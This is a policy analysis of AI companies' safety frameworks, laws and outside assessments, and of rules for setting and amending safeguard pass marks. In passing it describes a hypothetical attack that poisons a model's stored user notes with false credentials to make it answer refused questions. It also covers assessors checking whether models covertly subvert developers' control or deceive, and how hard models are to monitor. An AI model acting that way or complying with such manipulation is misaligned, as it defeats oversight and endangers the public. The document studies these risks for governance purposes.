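Before the 2026 revisions to the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 grades, they published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. It would reach 51 percent overall, but the result varies widely between the four parts of the assessment:

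| Part of the assessment | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The company frameworks are weakest on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerances, the thresholds for capabilities and safeguards, and the promise to pause if safeguards fall short. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they had much less to copy on acceptance criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance.

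The very low scores for numerical misuse targets are surprising, since xAI had already published its 1-in-20 figure. Stelling and colleagues credited xAI with an implicit risk tolerance for misuse, so they may have counted the figure as a tolerance and not as a safeguard target. In their scheme, a safeguard target should come with risk modelling that explains why meeting it keeps the risk within the tolerance, and xAI offered none.

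The risk treatment part covers the safeguards and the evidence that they will be enough. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Promises to halt were often just as vague, using phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development. OpenAI's halt clause is firmer, but Stelling and colleagues note that it only requires the company to specify safeguards before continuing, not to show that they work.

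The 2026 revisions change individual grades more than the overall result. Meta would probably gain marks for its figures and named decision-makers, and lose some for removing "Stop". xAI would lose its most measurable commitments. Google DeepMind still has no pass mark for misuse, and Microsoft's is still a verbal rating. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), another regular assessment of AI companies, similarly found that some of the updated frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions.

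The low scores partly reflect SaferAI's choice of standard, which comes from industries with decades of practice managing risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. A company that avoids numerical risk estimates because it thinks they are too unreliable would also score badly. The 51 percent figure is less open to this objection because it is based only on commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

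### Documents and conduct

Grading a framework shows what a company has promised and whether outsiders could detect a broken promise, but not whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, along with the subjectivity of scoring. They also assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

The third limitation matters most for pass marks, because a grader using a criterion such as "states a numerical limit" could give a limit of one lie in two on MASK as much credit as a limit derived from a risk tolerance. The grader would have to examine the test itself to tell them apart, as xAI's critics did.

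A company's conduct can also be better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI's framework set an exact limit, but the company released a coding model that apparently exceeded it. Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, although its policy didn't clearly require a pause.

To judge a company's conduct, an outsider has to compare a pass mark whose date is known with the score of the model the company then released. Outsiders can do this for BioTIER, MASK and Agentic Misalignment using Meta's July report. They couldn't at first do it for xAI's pass mark on misuse because, as the LessWrong post noted, the company hadn't disclosed whether its model met that mark.

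## What laws, codes and outside assessors require to be fixed in advance

xAI dropped its published pass marks in June 2026 without needing a regulator's approval. Governments could prevent such a change by setting the criterion themselves, or by making companies set one early and keep to it. None of the four main instruments does either for safeguards against misuse. The European Union comes closest, because developers that follow its code of practice must define acceptable risk and justify the definition to a regulator.

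| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Optional way to comply with a binding law | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the developer must set early | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Measurable risk tiers and a way of judging whether risk is acceptable | Its approach to thresholds and safeguards | Much the same as in California |
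| Who judges whether it is strict enough | Nobody outside the company | The EU's AI Office can | Nobody outside the company | Nobody yet, though a regulator can write rules |
| Who may change it | The company | The company, with reasons | The company, with published reasons | The company, within any such rules |

### The Seoul commitments

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies that signed up in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and to take input on those thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". More organisations had joined by February 2025.

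A footnote to the commitments lets companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, and states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it. A company could therefore have met its commitment by publishing an acceptance criterion, such as a 1 percent pass mark for red-teaming. Most chose capability thresholds, which left "adequately" undefined in the phrase "unless adequately mitigated".

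Governments could comment on a threshold but could not reject it, and companies could later raise their thresholds without breaking the agreement. The deadline also did little to make companies be specific. xAI, for example, met it with a draft that had no thresholds for misuse.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as biological attacks or loss of control over a model. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, but developers may use other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them a year later, such as demanding information or recalling a model. In 2025 Meta declined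 to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In Commitment 4 of that chapter, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, signatories undertake to specify acceptance criteria for systemic risk, judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. The detailed rules break this into steps:

1. For each main risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
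2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It justifies why this method keeps risk acceptable.
4. It applies the method with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well its safeguards work.
5. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then assess the risks again.

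The developer's framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that signatories must estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tiers. These rules require a company to put something in writing about a danger before its model poses it. Neither American law clearly requires this.

But while the tiers have to be measurable, the success of the safeguards does not. In the novice example, a company could define a tier precisely, as the ability to guide someone with undergraduate biology through a set of laboratory tasks, and require output filters and account monitoring for models in that tier. If red-teamers later got usable answers on 3 percent of the dangerous tasks, the framework would have no criterion for deciding whether that was acceptable. METR's template, which is based partly on the code, has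 the same gap where it relies on "appropriate safety margins".

The code's signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This should stop a company from using safeguards much worse than its rivals', but it can't guarantee enough protection, because even the best available filter may let through too much. The code separately requires safeguards that make the risk acceptable, so a company can't defend an unacceptable risk by pointing out that nobody has a better filter. The strength of that requirement depends on how the company has defined acceptable risk.

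A regulator can question that definition. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model before putting it on the market. The report has to justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can therefore judge the content of a criterion, which no authority can do under the Seoul commitments. However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the criterion beforehand, and it has no figure of its own for comparison. By the time it reads the report, the developer has a finished model and probably a launch date.

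Signatories reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to doubt them. They can change their criteria at that point, but they must explain each change and send the updated framework to the AI Office, so the office has the kind of dated record that pre-registration requires. The public may not see this record, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

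### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official bill summary reproduced by CalMatters.

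The framework must describe how the company approaches a list of subjects. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, these include the thresholds for catastrophic risk, the measures to reduce it, and how the company reviews whether those measures are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A company could satisfy the last item by writing that a committee reads the red-team report and makes a judgement, without stating what result would persuade the committee.

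The law also requires a company to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not set a level of protection that every company must reach. Suppose three companies release models that pose the same risk to the public, with attackers succeeding 3 percent of the time on each. A company whose framework sets a limit of 1 percent has broken the law. One with a limit of 5 percent has complied, and one that promised only "adequate" safeguards probably has too.

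SB 53 gives legal force to a criterion set in advance, but only if the company chooses to write one. It also gives companies a reason not to, because a precise promise is easier to break and the breach is easier to prove. xAI removed its figures about six months after the law took effect, possibly for unrelated reasons.

A company can change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could loosen a pass mark on 1 May, release a model on 8 May that would have failed the old mark, and disclose the change on 31 May. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model, and the law bars materially misleading statements about compliance. Requiring companies to publish the new version before it takes effect would remove the delay in disclosure.

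Legislators in both states tried to go further. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California SB 53* (2025) keeps a milder version of the idea in its findings, where legislators write that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings explain a law's purpose but impose no duty of their own.

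New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair, because a company can't know in advance what a court will call unreasonable. Legislators could have addressed it by specifying a level of protection, but they instead aligned the act with California's. From January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks they design themselves.

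Unlike California's law, New York's act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, broad authority to make rules under the act as well as to enforce it. The department might use this authority to require more specific frameworks, perhaps including a test and a pass mark for each threshold.

### METR at Anthropic

Even a precise criterion is of little use if only the company can see the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026.

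Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff take part and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

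METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company normally makes that judgement alone, but here METR applied Anthropic's threshold with access to private data and was less sure of the answer than Anthropic was.

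METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A criterion fixed in advance would be especially useful here, because assessors could report whether the evidence met it without revealing the evidence.

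### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the details of each role.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
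| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but many researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly acknowledges the limits. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which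 requests OpenAI refused.

### Whether assessors can hold a company to a criterion

An outsider could hold a dated copy of an acceptance criterion, approve the criterion before the test, or test the safeguards against it. The published terms don't give any of the assessors either of the first two roles. METR may well see Anthropic's internal standards, and Transluce will read some of OpenAI's safety case documents, so either might notice if a company later changed a criterion. But neither company has committed to giving its assessor a copy to keep, and the announcements don't mention any power to reject a criterion or stop a release.

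Apollo Research comes closest to testing against something fixed beforehand. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
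- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI published these claims before the assessment, and each could turn out to be false. Read literally, the second and third are strict, since a single clear attempt would refute them. But OpenAI hasn't said how much testing they require, so a short search that found nothing would support them as well as a long one. It also hasn't committed to any consequence if a claim proves false. The claims concern models acting on their own, so they don't help decide whether filters protect the public well enough against misuse.

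OpenAI's four claims follow a design that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed in September, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo warned then that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised an earlier difficulty, which is that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". OpenAI's claims partly answer her. A numerical pass mark would do so better, although Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control.

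Some publication rules would make it hard for assessors to reveal that a criterion was set late. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a team chose its pass mark after seeing the score, employees' accounts may be the only evidence. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least alert readers. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't warn the public that an unreleased model was failing. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions.

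*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws. But the report of an acceptance test should give the scores from both before and after the repairs, or a failure followed by a retest will look like a pass.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

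In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements that companies and countries could use to act together. The company went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes their central rule that passing each successive capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

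This is the same if-then commitment, but every leading developer would follow it, so a company whose safeguards failed would lose less by stopping.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. The measure is precise, and OpenAI has published how its own models' scores changed over time. Developers would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it up, since both affect the score. They could do that before any model reached the limit.

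A perplexity score measures only a model's capability. The first safety check, on how well people can monitor a model, has no pass mark yet, and OpenAI hasn't set the first threshold either. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* suggests that an agreement should also name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. The limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human abilities grow. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

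He is right that a limit means little if those bound by it can change it at will, but the proposal is a starting point for negotiation and the missing parts could still be added. The monitoring check is the urgent one. OpenAI already knows that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and other developers presumably know how their own models compare. A pass mark would therefore be more credible if people without access to those scores proposed it.

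## When a criterion may be changed after it is set

A company that sets a criterion two years before it needs one will sometimes get it wrong. It then needs a way to correct the criterion, but any procedure for doing so could also let it weaken a criterion that its safeguards are about to fail. Some of the people who designed the first frameworks now think companies committed to too much too early.

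### The case against early criteria

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes this case most fully. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he is defending his own work. He argues that a rigid commitment helps if its drafters predicted the future well, and otherwise makes it harder for a company to do the right thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a similar dilemma, in which experts understand the main AI risks so poorly that even pressure to follow voluntary standards could come too soon.

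One reason to change a criterion is that threats change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and act over many steps. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old security standard led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. This is a good argument for revising the list of attacks and defences, but not the risk tolerance, because a thousand deaths are as bad whichever attack causes them.

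Tests also go out of date. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, and that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. Pistillo, who proposes standard capability measures, acknowledges that an international standard usually takes about three years to write. He suggests that companies could start with what they already agree on, through a faster industry body, and let the standards organisations refine it. A company can also register a rule for choosing attacks, such as taking the 20 most effective public jailbreaks on the first day of testing, instead of a fixed list. The attacks then stay current without an amendment, though the rule doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

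Karnofsky also argues that people who find a requirement unreasonable may try to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose. Secret tasks and outside testers limit this. Making the criterion vague would not help, because a promise of "adequate" safeguards is even easier to satisfy on paper.

Karnofsky is more persuasive about how strict rules affect risk assessment. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy. But the pressure came from the consequences of pausing, not from the precision of the criterion. A vaguer standard with the same penalty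 would create the same pressure and make it easier to give in. A company could reduce the pressure by having outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Early criteria can also be too strict or too weak. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It couldn't show that the risk was low either, so nobody knows whether the protections were excessive. In an example from Pistillo, a safety case shows that the security standard a framework prescribes is too weak for a more capable model.

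Karnofsky proposes choosing goals that are ambitious but achievable, instead of deriving them from what would make the risk low. By analogy, he says he runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal best than when he aims for a world record. This is sensible advice for planning next year's engineering, but it fails as a way to set an acceptance criterion, because what a company considers achievable depends on the safeguards it has or expects to build. A company can publish both an achievable goal and a release requirement, for instance 90 percent effectiveness this year and 95 percent for release. Anthropic declined to define its higher levels in a way that would make compliance easy, saying this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

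The last argument is the hardest to answer. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. Other drafters will presumably be cautious too if they expect their promises to bind them.

Critics reply that a promise has little value if the company can withdraw it whenever it likes. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that defined risk thresholds make commitments falsifiable and prevent companies from changing the standard after the fact. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader accepts that a company might adjust its safeguards as it learns, but sees dropping the if-then commitment itself as a broken promise. Karnofsky answers that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He adds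 that the rewrite took about a year of effort, so Anthropic can't simply revise its policy at any time.

A modest promise that a company keeps is more useful than an ambitious one it drops, but if a company can quietly drop any promise, it has no reason to make modest ones. A known procedure for correcting mistakes would help with both problems. Drafters could be specific without fearing that an error would bind them for good, and readers could see when the company had used the procedure.

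### Rules for amending a criterion

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but he also wants readers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a policy is wrong. Readers can do that only if they know what changed.

Outsiders often can't tell from a company's own account how a revision changed its commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of company frameworks with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Across eight revisions with such an account, Zhu counted 392 changes that affected a company's commitments. The accounts did not mention 30 percent of these changes, and for another 34 percent they mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI research while announcing that it had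 "sharpened" its capability levels.

Across all twelve revisions Zhu traced, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies' accounts of the revisions failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Language models did much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the rates fall if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments. Even so, readers who rely on a company's summary will tend to think a framework is stricter than it is.

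An amendment needs a date, a reason and a marked-up copy showing the old and new text. In one revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, while the written summaries left out two. Zhu also proposes that companies list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. California's law requires a justification, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but a company can meet either requirement without listing every commitment it weakened.

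Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they want to change the main outcome of a trial that has already started. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has looked at the trial's results, and who is making the decision. A change is more credible if the information came from outside the trial and the people deciding haven't seen its data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes an eczema trial in which the researchers raised their target from 200 participants to 303, because new research suggested that a smaller improvement than the trial had been designed to detect was still meaningful.

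Evans warns that researchers may have a "sense" of the results before any formal analysis. The company's own engineers can hardly avoid this in a safeguard test, because they need to attack their system to repair it. The company can instead leave changes to the criterion to someone who has not seen the scores or discussed them with the engineers.

The leaders of a clinical trial may sometimes learn how many patients have died in total without learning which treatment did better, though Evans notes that even the total can give hints. Sharing a red team's overall success rate in the same way would be unsafe, because that rate is the result that will be compared with the pass mark. An amendment based on the scores so far is therefore made after seeing the results. Before testing ends, people deciding on an amendment could safely learn how many attempts the testers had completed or how many logs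 were missing, but not how many attacks had worked.

The company should also keep reporting the result under the old criterion. The heart-drug trial CAPRICORN did something similar after fewer patients died than its planners had expected. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how the trial's steering committee kept deaths as one main outcome and added a second, which combined deaths and cardiovascular hospital admissions. The committee split the trial's 5 percent allowance for false positives, giving 4.5 percent to the new outcome and 0.5 percent to the old one.

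A company that wanted to release a model if it passed either of two safeguard tests would similarly need to split the 5 percent allowance between them. With a pass mark of 0.1 percent, the test with a 4.5 percent allowance would take 3,100 clean attempts and the one with 0.5 percent would take 5,296. If the model has to pass both tests, the company doesn't need to split the allowance, because safeguards that are inadequate on either test still have at most a 5 percent chance of passing overall.

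Somebody without a stake in the release should approve the amendment. Evans thinks a trial's sponsors and investigators may be the wrong people to approve a change, as may its monitoring committee if it has seen interim data. He suggests an outside committee that hasn't seen the data. An AI company could likewise appoint a small panel whose members own no shares, receive the same fee whatever they decide, and can't see the scores. Evaluators now working inside companies could advise the panel, but those who have seen test results shouldn't vote.

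Finally, tightening a criterion should be easier than loosening it. A company could tighten its criterion immediately and without anyone's approval. To loosen it, the company would need the panel's approval and a public notice period, and the looser criterion would apply only to later models. Karnofsky would object to treating the two differently, but the company gains from a looser criterion while the public bears much of the added risk, and that is a reason for extra checks even if the company acts in good faith.

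Loosening a criterion will sometimes be justified. If biologists find that a tenth of the "dangerous" tasks can be answered with textbook facts, the panel should be able to remove them, even if that lowers the attackers' success rate. A company might also request a looser criterion because a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

If an amendment tightens one part of a criterion and loosens another, the panel should count it as loosening, as Zhu does. For example, a company might raise the number of attempts but drop the hardest kind of attack. The panel should also compare every amendment with both the original criterion and the latest one, because small changes add up. Five increases of 20 percent each would turn a pass mark of 0.1 percent into about 0.25 percent. The Frontier Model Forum warns of a similar "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk that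 looks acceptable on its own.

The asymmetry may make a company hesitate to tighten a criterion, because tightening is hard to reverse. The company could instead tighten the criterion for a single model and decide later whether to keep the change.

### A test that becomes obsolete two weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 June. Months ago it registered a test in which outside attackers make 3,000 independent attempts, each from a new account. To pass, the company must show with 95 percent confidence that the attackers' success rate is below 0.1 percent. Testing starts on 8 June.

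On 1 June a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, which exploits the notes the model keeps about each user between conversations. The researcher shows that an attacker can spend several days filling those notes with false evidence that they are a vetted biosecurity scientist. The model then answers questions it would otherwise refuse. The registered test can't detect this weakness because it uses only new accounts.

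In an acceptable amendment, the company asks its outside panel on 2 June for a new test. The panel doesn't speak to the engineers, who have already begun trying the attack and repairing the filters. On 4 June the panel adds a second set of 3,000 attempts, from accounts that attackers have spent a week preparing, with the same pass mark. The company must now pass both parts, and it postpones the release. In early July it reports no successes in the original test and 11 in the new one, so the safeguards have failed and the company delays the release again.

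In an example of an unacceptable amendment, the engineers try the attack on 2 June and it works 4 percent of the time. On 11 June the company withdraws the registered test as obsolete and replaces it with a different measure, the share of malicious accounts that its monitoring closes within a day. It requires 90 percent, when its internal records already show 93 percent. The head of product approves the change, and the model goes on sale on 15 June.

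| What an outsider could check | Acceptable amendment | Unacceptable amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | The new attack | The new attack |
| Date | 4 June, before testing | 11 June, after testing had begun |
| Original test | Completed and reported | Withdrawn, with no result reported |
| New test | Uses the new attack, with the old pass mark | Never uses the new attack |
| Approval | Panel with no access to scores | Head of product |
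| Release | Postponed | On schedule |

Both companies give the same reason, and both are telling the truth. If each published only its final test and the result, an outsider would have little basis for trusting one more than the other. The full record wouldn't show that the second company's engineers had already tried the attack, but it would show the missing result and the change of measure, which would be enough to raise suspicion.

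The first company's caution also makes an unnecessary failure more likely. If each kind of attack had a true success rate of only 0.01 percent, the safeguards would have a 74 percent chance of passing each part and a 55 percent chance of passing both. The panel could have reduced this problem by allowing up to two successful attacks in about 6,300 attempts for each part, which would raise the chance of passing both to about 95 percent. The panel would have to choose that version before testing, and the company would have to pay for more than twice as many attempts.

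If the attack instead appeared halfway through testing, the company could adapt a design Evans describes for large trials, in which researchers use the first stage to choose an outcome and test it only on data they collect afterwards. The company would learn about the attack from its early attempts, then start again with new attackers and count only the new results. It should still publish the early results.

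Even a proper amendment can look suspicious if the company is late to publish the rule allowing it. The leaders of ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, changed its main outcome in January 2018, 11 months before they expected to finish. In *A conversation with Dr. David J. Maron*, one of those leaders says the protocol allowed the change, after review by an independent body, if there were too few heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. But according to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, a critical commentary, the full 2012 protocol containing that rule appeared on the public registry only in February 2018. Critics therefore learned of the change before they could read the rule that permitted it. An AI company can avoid this by publishing its amendment rules when it first registers a test.

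### How far ahead to write criteria

The further ahead a company writes a criterion, the more amendments the criterion is likely to need. The company could write a full criterion for the next capability level only, set just the required outcome for more distant levels, or promise to pause whenever a model reaches a level that has no criterion.

Developers who specify safeguards only one level beyond their current models are writing for models similar to those they understand. GovAI reports that Anthropic used to specify safeguards two levels ahead, though it never clearly defined the higher levels, and now specifies them only one level ahead because it considers the longer range "overly rigid". Karnofsky thinks detailed lists of safeguards make sense only where developers have a fairly good idea of what should be on them.

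The drawback is that AI may improve faster than companies can write criteria. One model could pass two levels at once, and the company would then have to write the criterion for the second level after the model was finished. Even for the next level, the drafters will usually know how their current safeguards perform and may choose a standard they expect to meet.

A company that sets only the outcome doesn't have to guess which tests or filters will exist. It might fix one tolerance for every future level, then work out how effective safeguards must be once it can estimate how dangerous a model would be without them. Pistillo's proposal is similar in form, since developers would promise not to scale or deploy a system further until a safety case shows that it is safe. Collman and colleagues, who want much stricter limits than Karnofsky does, also think a company's risk estimates might best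 be "continually updated". The company can revise its estimates as it learns without changing the tolerance.

However, someone still has to turn the outcome into a test, perhaps under pressure to release. A distant outcome is also a poor guide for engineers. Karnofsky found the goals for Anthropic's next safety level "daunting and abstract", and felt the company could only gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope it had more time. Specifying the tolerance and the attacker's skills and resources early would make the outcome more concrete and leave less to settle later.

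A default pause gives the company a strong reason to finish writing its criteria. OpenAI's framework contained such a rule for its Critical level. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and argues that companies should now honour the promises they would have made a few years ago. Its example is a 2020 commitment to pause if AI appeared deceptive, a condition it argues models have met or nearly met. It concludes that development should pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. But nobody can check what a company would have promised in 2020, and people will remember their past caution differently.

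Pausing would burden a developer more than the other two options. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky adds that there may be a long period when a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. A pause also creates pressure to deny that a model has reached the threshold, or to quickly write a weak criterion so that the pause can end. Requiring the outside panel to approve the new criterion would address the risk of a weak one. Limiting the pause to release and the largest training runs would reduce the burden on the developer but would let some risky work continue.

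These options work better together. A company could keep a full criterion ready for the next level, fix the tolerance and the attacker for the levels beyond, and pause releases if a model reaches one of those levels before its full criterion is ready. The Frontier Model Forum values if-then commitments partly because companies don't have to invest in safeguards too early. That is a reason to delay building expensive defences, but a much weaker reason to delay writing the criterion, which takes little work by comparison.
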